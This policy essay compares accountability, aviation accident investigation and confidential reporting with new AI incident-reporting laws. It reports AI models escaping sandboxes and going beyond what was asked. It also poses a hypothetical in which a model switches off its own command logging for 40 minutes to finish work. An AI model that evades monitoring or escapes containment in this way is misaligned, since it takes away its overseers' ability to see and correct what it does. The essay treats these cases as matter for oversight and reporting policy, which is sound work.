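The company could do better by telling engineers at the start of a project that, after any injury, they will have to explain to a reviewer how they weighed the evidence. It could collect their written assessments before anyone takes a public position and choose a reviewer who has not expressed an opinion, although the engineers would still know what their employer hoped to hear.

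Even a well-designed review might do little about identity-protective reasoning. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* describes accountability as a remedy for biases that come from overlooking information or paying too little attention to one's own reasoning. A review could make an engineer who checks only the unwelcome reports check the others too. But if she already checks everything and gives unwelcome evidence too little weight, the review may only lead her to prepare a better defence.

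*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports that students who expected to justify their decisions favoured their own group less when sharing out imaginary rewards. But Lu and colleagues found no benefit from accountability in three further experiments with 2,239 people, although the participants faced little real scrutiny. Combining accountability with an instruction about self-interest did not reduce the bias in their final experiment either, so the earlier success of education needs to be replicated.

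Most of this work has used students in laboratories, and the few studies of professionals have had mixed results. Accountable Governance, a research project, reports that accountability helped professional regulators recall information accurately and stopped them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff who felt accountable sometimes emphasised information that the people they answered to would accept, even when other information was more accurate. Engineers who answer to a product manager may be more like the advertising staff than the regulators.

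### Opponents who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree must describe each other's views fairly, design a test together, and say in advance which results would change their minds. This makes it harder for either side to find new faults in the test if the results go against them.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tried this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who had excellent records in forecasting competitions. The eleven who were worried were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

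For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other side's views. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate of catastrophe before | 0.10% | 25% |
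| Median estimate of catastrophe after | 0.12% | 20% |

The discussion probably changed estimates even less than these figures suggest. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with those arguments is a poor explanation for their disagreement, though Field had suggested that it explains much of the disagreement among AI experts. But the project does not show that either side was protecting its identity. Most participants had already thought about the subject, so they had little reason to expect a few weeks of argument to change their minds. If a sceptic who starts at 0.1% thought she had more than a one-in-ten chance of ending above 1%, her estimate should already be higher.

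Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. Four independent pieces of evidence as strong as the report on the robot would have a combined ratio of 256. Two careful people could therefore differ this much because one accepted four fairly ordinary arguments that the other thought worthless. Worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations and assumed that the world usually changes slowly.

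Identity may still have influenced which arguments people accepted. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that safety researchers had more to lose, because being right would make them among the most important people in history. But superforecasters also had something to lose, since their reputation rests on methods that the worried participants thought unsuitable for an unprecedented technology. Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. That could reflect loyalty, although Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

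The project did make the disagreement more precise. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as a halving of the population, within the next thousand years, and the worried participants gave 40%. One of the best tests they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2.

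In the 2022 tournament from which the sceptics came, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But participants in the later project had not treated progress in most AI abilities as strong evidence about the danger, so a sceptic could accept this error and change her estimate very little without contradicting herself.

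Adversarial collaboration should work better on questions that researchers can answer within months. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), Bowes and colleagues used two preregistered studies of 6,181 Americans to test rival hypotheses about how political ideology relates to how willing people are to revise their beliefs in response to evidence. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help opposing scientists with a dispute about how readily people notice members of minorities.

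The dispute over the robot's brakes is also of this kind. The engineer and the outside investigators could agree on the floor surface, the clock and the number of tests before anyone ran them. Each could also write down how much, say, five late stops in forty tests would change their opinion. If the engineer then objected to the floor, everyone would know that she had approved it. She could still be right, since tests sometimes reveal unexpected problems, but she would have to explain why she had not objected earlier. The company would also have to agree to the tests, because it owns the robots and the logs.

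## Independent investigation and confidential reporting in aviation

The robot company could block a joint test of its brakes because it owns the robots and the logs. An aircraft manufacturer cannot block the investigation of an airliner crash in the United States this way, because the National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts under the Board's direction, but the Board decides the cause without them. NASA also runs a confidential system that collects reports of mistakes and hazards before they cause deaths.

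### Separating the investigator from the regulator

Congress created the Board in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and made it a separate agency in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" of the others. The department regulates transport, so an accident may expose the department's own mistakes. The Board has used its independence, for instance, to criticise both Boeing and the aviation regulator, the FAA, over the door-plug accident.

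The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. According to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), staff draft a report for major accidents and the members vote on the probable cause. In 2025 the members adopted 18 reports themselves and left the other 1,418 to staff.

Other countries follow standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010), the country where an aircraft crashed is responsible for the investigation. Its chief investigator must have unrestricted control of the wreckage and recorders, so neither the airline nor the manufacturer can decide who examines them. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Investigators must keep witness statements and cockpit recordings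 out of other proceedings, unless the justice authorities decide that disclosure outweighs the harm it could do to future investigations.

The no-blame rule makes it safer for people to talk, but it can't stop them from feeling blamed. A Boeing factory manager who takes pride in her work is unlikely to see the Board's verdict on the door plug as neutral. The rule also does not bind prosecutors, who charged the operator of the Uber test car after the Board had published its findings.

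The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of a Board accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. If findings could decide lawsuits, companies would have more reason to fight over them. The rule can also help companies in court. *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, records that people suing General Electric and United Airlines over the crash wanted to show the jury the Board's report, and that both companies asked the court to exclude it. Plaintiffs can still use facts from an investigation, but they must persuade the jury of the cause without the Board's conclusions.

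If the government in charge of an investigation has something to hide, investigators need independence from it as well as from the manufacturer. After some recent crashes in which investigators suspected an attack, countries ended the safety investigation or handed it to another body. In March 2026 ICAO responded with guidance that countries with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation to another country or invite outside observers. The changes take effect in November 2028, but delegating and inviting observers will be optional.

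### How manufacturers take part

According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the Board has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus 500 in other kinds of transport. It needs outside experts, and the people who know an aircraft best usually work for the company that built it. The Board therefore invites manufacturers, airlines, unions and others to join an investigation as "parties". It can choose all of them except the FAA, which takes part by law.

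| Stage | What the Board does | What a manufacturer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Leads each group of specialists | Supply technical staff, who must not withhold anything relevant |
| Recording facts | Writes the factual report | Check it for accuracy and object to errors |
| Analysis | Works without the parties | Submit its own proposed findings, which become public |
| Deciding the cause | Votes in a public meeting | Watch, but not speak to the members |
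| Talking to the press | Releases verified facts | Describe its product in general terms, but not deny that it played a part or criticise the crew |

Company staff accept these rules by signing the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. The Board does not admit lawyers or insurers' representatives, and it generally keeps out executives without technical expertise. A company that breaks the rules can lose its place in the investigation.

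These exclusions address money and legal caution more directly than identity. They bar people whose job is to protect the company in court but admit engineers, who may have designed the part that failed. Such an engineer could sincerely think an awkward test result unimportant, but she works under a Board investigator and beside people from other organisations. Everyone in the group signs its notes, and anyone who disagrees must write down the specific objection, so any objections she has to the facts are on record before she knows what the Board will conclude.

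The restrictions on talking to the press may also help her employer think clearly, because they stop it from taking a public position, as Cruise did, before the facts are known.

Critics object that the companies with the most to lose help to determine an accident's cause. When Salon (1999) reported this complaint, the system's defenders replied that all the parties have conflicts of interest, so each has a reason to watch the others. The Board's chairman had asked RAND, a research organisation, to study the problem. In RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the arrangement worked well in most circumstances, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation or public confidence in it.

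The defence works only if the parties want different things. An airline will gladly point to a design fault, and a pilots' union will resist a finding of pilot error. But rivals can share an assumption, such as that a trained crew will always counter a certain fault, and then none of them has a reason to question it. Some of the people affected also have no party status. AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations* criticises the fact that survivors never become parties, although passengers' groups could hire experts.

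The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that some experts wanted the Board to rely more on government laboratories and universities. It also noted concerns that companies were lobbying officials about the wording of findings. Academics would have less to protect than a manufacturer's engineers, but they would also know less about the aircraft and would still need the manufacturer's drawings and data.

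### One report's path through NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

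The FAA wanted to collect such warnings but recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot whose chart differs from the controller's flies her holding pattern, the loop in which aircraft wait to land, in the wrong direction. She reports it to NASA. Under the procedure in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read her report within five working days. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name on it. Hers describes neither, so an analyst may phone her to clarify details, and NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries her name and a date stamp, as proof that she reported.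 NASA keeps no copy of the strip. Staff remove anything else that could identify her and eventually destroy the original report.

The FAA may still learn of her mistake from another source, such as the controller, and find that she broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if her case meets several conditions. She must have reported within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that she is unfit to fly. She must also have had no other FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years. A finding counts even if it carries no penalty, so after this one she would lose the protection for five years.

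NASA cannot correct aviation charts, but it can alert those who can. In 2023 it issued an alert about a charting discrepancy in the holding pattern at Gipper, a navigation beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said it should have the charts corrected by 5 October.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It also uses the reports in research, a public database and a monthly newsletter.

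Most of the reports come from people who fly aircraft. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, while mechanics sent 260. Anyone may report, including an engineer at a manufacturer, but the protection offers her little because she probably fears her employer more than the FAA. If only ten people know about a fault, removing her name from the report may not hide her identity.

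### Honest mistakes and recklessness

The conditions on the pilot's protection reflect an idea called just culture. An organisation with a just culture does not punish staff for honest mistakes, but it holds them responsible for recklessness and deliberate violations. In a newsletter from GAJSC (2025), a safety committee for non-airline flying, a former vice-president of air traffic services recalled that controllers and technicians could admit unintentional errors without fear for their careers. Their reports helped managers find dangers before an accident happened.

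The line between error and recklessness is hard to draw. A pilot who flies too low because she misread her altimeter has made an honest mistake, and one who flies low to impress a friend has broken the rules on purpose. A pilot who flies too low because she chose not to check her altimeter falls somewhere in between, since she did not mean to be low. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the Board agreed that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so it did not qualify for the waiver.

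Excluding accidents also fits badly with the principle. Two pilots can make the same mistake, and the one whose aircraft hits something loses the protection through bad luck. Investigators need to know who was involved in an accident, but a pilot whose mistake has hurt someone already has the most reason to deny it, and this scheme does not encourage her to admit it.

Just culture also does little for people whose pride keeps them from seeing their mistakes. A pilot knows she turned the wrong way once the controller tells her, but a robot engineer may sincerely believe she has nothing to report.

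### Whether flying is safer as a result

Flying is much safer than it was in the 1970s, but engines, radar, simulators and cockpit warnings have all improved since then. NASA says its reporting system contributed to some of these advances, including collision-avoidance equipment and a 1981 rule limiting distractions in the cockpit. If that is right, any measure of the benefit of better equipment would include some of the benefit of reporting.

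Annual totals vary too much to settle the matter. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 12 fatal airliner accidents in 2025, down from 15 in 2024, but deaths among passengers and crew rose from 268 to 420. The number of reports is no better a measure of safety. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's air travel.

The Board measures its influence by how many of its recommendations are carried out. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed. The aviation rate for 2025 was lower, with 17 recommendations closed as acceptable and eight as unacceptable. The overall rate shows that regulators and companies usually act on the Board's advice, but not whether the advice saved lives. It may also be high partly because the Board avoids proposing things that nobody would accept. The Board's chairwoman, Jennifer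 Homendy, concedes that its full impact is difficult to quantify, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

The best evidence comes from individual faults. In one case, two charts disagreed, NASA passed on the warning, and the FAA undertook to correct them. Among thousands of such alerts, some probably prevented a crash, although nobody can say which. Researchers could learn more by comparing groups of workers who gained protection from penalties at different times, and checking whether the dangers each group was best placed to notice then became less common.

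Collecting warnings does not ensure that anyone uses them well. According to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, the most serious runway incursions (aircraft, vehicles or people on a runway when they should not be) rose from nine to about 13. With numbers this small, the rise could be chance. But the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that the FAA lacked "an integrated approach" to analysing data on these incursions.

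### Copying the model in hospitals

American hospitals, fire services and construction firms have built their own reporting systems, which NASA presents as a sign of the model's value. Their adoption of the model shows that it is attractive, but NASA gives no results for patients, and researchers cannot infer them from counts of reports. Suppose a hospital's staff make 2,000 medication errors a year and report 200. After the hospital promises not to punish honest mistakes, they make 1,600 errors and report 400. Reports have doubled, but they would also have doubled if staff had made 2,400 errors and reported 400. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a separate count of errors, perhaps from a random sample of patients' records before and after the change.

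Confidential reporting may achieve less in medicine than in aviation. Doctors, unlike pilots, do not share the danger with the people in their care. Medical harm is also harder to recognize than a crash, because a patient who dies after an error may already have been very ill. This leaves more room for doubt to a doctor who wants to think well of her work. Correcting one aviation chart can help every pilot who uses it, but hospitals differ in their equipment and routines, so each may have to solve the same problem itself. A hospital that collects its own staff's reports also lacks the independence that NASA has from the FAA.

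### Why a second 737 MAX crashed

These institutions did not prevent the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, 132 days after the first. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that countries should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months. A final report on that schedule would have come more than seven months after the second crash. But investigators can issue warnings before they finish. The Board sent the FAA urgent recommendations 37 days after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once. An equally fast warning about the MAX would have arrived in early December 2018, three months before the second crash.

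The basic facts were accessible, but some other information was harder to get. Indonesia led the first investigation, and the United States was entitled to join, with Boeing staff as advisers, because the aircraft had been designed and built there. Annex 13 required those advisers to hand over everything relevant. Pilots learned of the false sensor readings within days, but evidence that pilots might not cope with them, such as Boeing's ten-second simulator result, spread more slowly. The Board did not publish its criticism of Boeing's assumptions about pilots until after the second crash.

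The clearest failure was that the FAA did not ground the MAX after the first crash. Investigators can only make recommendations, but the FAA could have ordered a grounding at any time. By December it had its own estimate of the danger, but it relied on pilots to manage until the new software was ready. Boeing no longer controlled how the first crash was interpreted, because the investigation was independent, but the FAA, which had approved the design, still decided whether the rest of the fleet could fly.

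The foreign authorities that grounded the MAX before the FAA did had not been responsible for its original approval, which fits the idea that people with less to defend find it easier to act. But they grounded it only after the second crash, so their independence from that approval had made little difference after the first.

Congress could give the Board the power to ground aircraft, but the Board would then have its own decisions to defend. If it let an aircraft keep flying and the aircraft crashed, it would have to investigate its own judgement, a conflict Congress tried to prevent in 1974. A smaller change would require the FAA to publish its risk estimate and its reasons whenever it keeps an aircraft flying with a known fault that has caused a fatal crash. Under such a rule, pilots, airlines and foreign regulators could have questioned the FAA's assumption about how rarely crews would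 respond wrongly.

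## Reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside review for AI developers

When an AI model misbehaves, no outside investigator takes charge of the company's servers the way air-crash investigators take charge of wreckage. Outsiders usually hear about the event only if someone at the company decides there is something to report. California, New York and the European Union have recently imposed reporting duties on AI developers, and American road-safety officials have required reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Such a duty can avoid an engineer's bias only if it applies before she has decided what the event means.

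In December 2026 two of the four sets of rules below had not yet taken effect.

| | US crash-reporting order | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2021 (current version since June 2025) | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | From 2 December 2027 or later |
| Who reports | 106 named companies | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Large developers of such models | Companies that supply the systems |
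| What they report | Crashes with the automation on | "Critical safety incidents" | Incidents defined along California's lines | Deaths and other serious harm |
| Deadline | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for others | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Who reads the reports | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
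| Penalty | Up to $27,874 a day per violation, to a maximum of about $139 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Fines under national law |

### Crashes of automated vehicles

The crash-reporting order leaves companies the least room for interpretation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers cars that drive themselves and cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. It must report within five days if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

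The duty to report a crash begins when the company receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it had defined "crash" broadly to limit companies' need for subjective judgement. The company must report a crash even if its engineer is sure that the cyclist swerved.

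She can still influence how the company describes it. An earlier version of this order required Cruise to report the San Francisco crash, but the company chose which facts to include, and its first report left out the dragging.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Until then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), that deadline forced them to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA added that most companies contacted it immediately about notable crashes anyway. Cruise did too, but its early contact did not give the agency a full account.

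Two other changes removed possible checks on a biased report. Previously, if one company built the driving system and another operated the car, they might both have to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information. NHTSA had found that duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. But a second account from a company with different interests gives NHTSA an easy way to check the first, and the second company now decides whether its information differs enough to require a report. Companies also no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing to report, so NHTSA can't tell from a company's silence whether it had no crashes or failed to report one.

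Under the order, companies can report only the crashes they know about. Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. This does not show that anyone at Ford deliberately avoided the information. But a company that would rather not know has little reason to improve its data collection, so Consumer Reports wanted companies that can monitor their vehicles to have a duty to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition, replying that the definition already covered information from any source.

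NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because reporting them would create more work for companies. If a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus and hits nothing, the order does not require a report.

### Incidents at AI companies in California and New York

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

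- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
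- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Only the last kind can apply before a model has done any harm. To recognise it, someone at the company must judge that the model was deceptive and that the danger has materially increased.

This definition may leave out some recent events. KQED reported that OpenAI had paused an unreleased model after it escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and posted to GitHub. If nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the model had used deception and the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. KQED also described an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model that broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than asked.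 Anthropic could argue that this happened in a test designed to provoke it. Adam Raine's death would probably not count, because the law mainly covers catastrophes and "loss of control", a term it does not define.

The 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and until then the public has no official count. In September 2026, Mission Local noted that Reuters had linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May involving autonomous agents. Outsiders can't tell from such a story whether a company had reported the incident to the state in confidence.

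Only the attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom it is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the case for this approach, which is that the state can start with transparency and gather evidence for later regulation. That is reasonable for a new industry, but evidence from developers' own reports will omit whatever they did not recognise as an incident.

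New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it the following March to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Pozza, Scott and White describe the 72-hour deadline as a marked difference between the two laws. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The state's attorney general will enforce the law, and IRMI notes that private citizens will not be able to sue under it.

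SB 53 and the RAISE Act may both be temporary. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own.

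Companies share some information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists counts of banned accounts and reports on people who misused a company's models. A company can publish these with little threat to its self-image, because customers caused the harm and its own staff caught them. The Institute also describes an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others to tell each other about threats and vulnerabilities, which could include their own faults.

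### The European Union

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. One applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. In July 2026 the EU delayed the rules for these systems, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

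The European Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025. According to AI CERTs, companies will have two days to report a widespread infringement or an incident affecting critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious outcomes. Under Article 73 of the Act, a company must report once it establishes that its system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have done so. After a death, suspicion is enough, but the company still has to suspect its own system. If a patient dies after a hospital's software gives her a low priority, an engineer who sincerely blames the nurses may never suspect the software.

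The other duty, already in force, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply, and the Commission can fine them a percentage of their worldwide turnover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the July amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. One office will therefore see incidents involving both the model and the product, which should make it harder for a developer's model and product teams to blame each other.

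### A gap in the log

Suppose a large Californian AI company uses an unreleased model to maintain its own computers. One night the model switches off the program that records its commands, works for 40 minutes, and switches it back on. It does no visible damage. The next morning, the engineer who built the program notices the gap. She is proud of the program and believes nothing could get around it for long. She also has a plausible explanation: recording slowed the computers down, and the model had instructions to finish quickly.

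Nobody had set up a test, so this is a critical safety incident if three other conditions hold: the model used deception, it did so to get round the company's monitoring, and the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Suppose the three are independent and a neutral reviewer gives each an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is then 51%, so the reviewer would report the gap if the threshold for reporting is "more likely than not". If the engineer lowers each estimate to 65%, the combined chance falls to 27%. Each of her estimates is plausible, but together they lead her to record the event as an ordinary bug.

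The company's lawyers do not read bug reports, so nobody responsible for reporting learns of the gap. SB 53's 15-day reporting period arguably never begins, because nobody, including the engineer, thinks there is an incident to report. New York's shorter deadline would not help for the same reason. The EU's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, so it would probably not apply. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. Those summaries could mention the gap, but the people writing them would rely on the engineer's account.

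SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. If the company assured the state that its monitoring had never failed, the engineer's sincerity would not be a complete defence. But someone would first have to tell the attorney general about the gap in monitoring.

Lawmakers could copy the crash order by requiring a report whenever a model switches off or alters its own monitoring, whatever the reason. The engineer would report the gap and add her explanation, and someone with no pride in the recording program could assess that explanation. This rule would miss any kind of incident that nobody thought to list, so it would have to supplement the present definition rather than replace it.

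### Cost, over-reporting and trade secrets

The developers covered by SB 53's penalties could afford broader reporting duties, though companies can object that these would waste their time. NHTSA expects about 9,574 crash reports a year from 110 companies and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare, for a total cost of about $2.4 million, or $22,000 per company. AI incidents would probably take longer to describe than most crashes, but these developers could afford to spend much more than that.

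A more serious worry is that regulators would receive so many trivial reports that they would overlook the important ones. NHTSA expects to spend 15 minutes on each of three-quarters of its reports and an average of two hours on each of the rest. That comes to about 6,600 hours a year, or the work of three or four people, which is manageable. But an official who reads hundreds of harmless reports about gaps in logs may begin to treat such gaps as normal, much as shuttle engineers did with damaged O-rings. A regulator could reduce this danger by fully investigating a random sample of all reports.

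Crash reports are also easier to check than AI developers' reports. NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification, saying it would delay reports and the agency already compares them with police records, news stories and complaints. A gap in an AI developer's internal log leaves no police record or bystander's video, so the case for outside verification is stronger for AI models than for cars.

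Trade secrets can justify limiting who reads a report, but not letting the developer decide whether to send one. NHTSA receives complete crash reports and publishes them with redactions. Companies can request confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports argues that the description should rarely be secret, because researchers need it to understand what happened. California keeps entire incident reports confidential, so if the Office of Emergency Services accepts a developer's interpretation too readily, nobody else is likely to challenge it.

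### Protection for staff who speak up

A colleague who disagrees with the engineer might want to report the gap himself. SB 53 protects him if his job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. He must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. He may then tell the attorney general, a federal authority, his manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update him monthly on what they have done about his report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

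If the company fires him a month later for missing deadlines, he can sue. He must show that his report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protection would not cover an employee who only maintains the servers. California's general whistleblower law would still cover him if he reported a violation, but perhaps not if he warned of a danger that the company was handling legally. SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not mention contractors, former employees or disclosures to journalists. Its protection for warnings about danger covers only catastrophic risks, so someone who feared that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to harm themselves would have to rely on other laws.

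Under the exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024, former staff risked losing shares they had already earned. SB 53 now bars developers from using a contract to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but it does not clearly prevent them from paying departing staff not to criticise them in public. Owning shares can also discourage people from speaking up, even without such an agreement. If an employee owns $2 million of shares and her warning would cut the price by 10%, she would lose $200,000 by speaking up, and no law against retaliation would compensate her.

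New York's final law has no whistleblower chapter of its own, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists protection for employees who flag risks among the original bill's main requirements. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

These protections help most when people at a company disagree. If the engineer's whole team accepts her explanation of the gap, nobody will think there is anything to disclose.

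### Who lets outside evaluators in

An outside evaluator might notice what the team has missed. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they use outside evaluators and how much those evaluators helped assess each new model, but a developer can comply by saying that none did. Mission Local reports that an earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given outside auditors more power. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". New York's original bill also required a third party to review each developer's safety plan.

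Without rules on outside review, the developer chooses the evaluator, grants access and can refuse to renew it. SB 53 does not specify who should pay for the review. METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic about what the evidence meant, but Anthropic decided what evidence METR saw and how much of it readers saw.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact the documents it must publish only to protect such things as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The retained text does not help readers at the time, but an investigator could later use it to check whether the company had removed a legitimate secret or something merely embarrassing.

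The EU has stronger powers under Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model through the AI Office and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The developer cannot veto the evaluation. But the Commission will mainly use this power when it already has questions about a model, and the engineer's bug report would not raise any.

Outside evaluators have loyalties of their own. An evaluator who wants another invitation may soften her criticism, and one who has spent years warning about AI may find danger too easily. Even if every evaluator is honest, some will be stricter than others, and a developer that can choose its evaluator may end up with the least strict. A regulator could choose the evaluator and pay her from a fee charged to all developers, which would remove much of the incentive to please the company. The evaluator and the developer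 could also agree in advance on which results would count as a failure, to guard against a bias toward finding danger. Neither measure would do much about assumptions that evaluators and developers share, and most people who can evaluate these models have worked for a developer or alongside its staff.

The kind of access an evaluator has matters as much as the choice of evaluator. If she could search the company's logs at any time, she could find the 40-minute gap without relying on the engineer's explanation. If she saw only documents the company selected, she would learn of the gap only if someone there had already thought it important.
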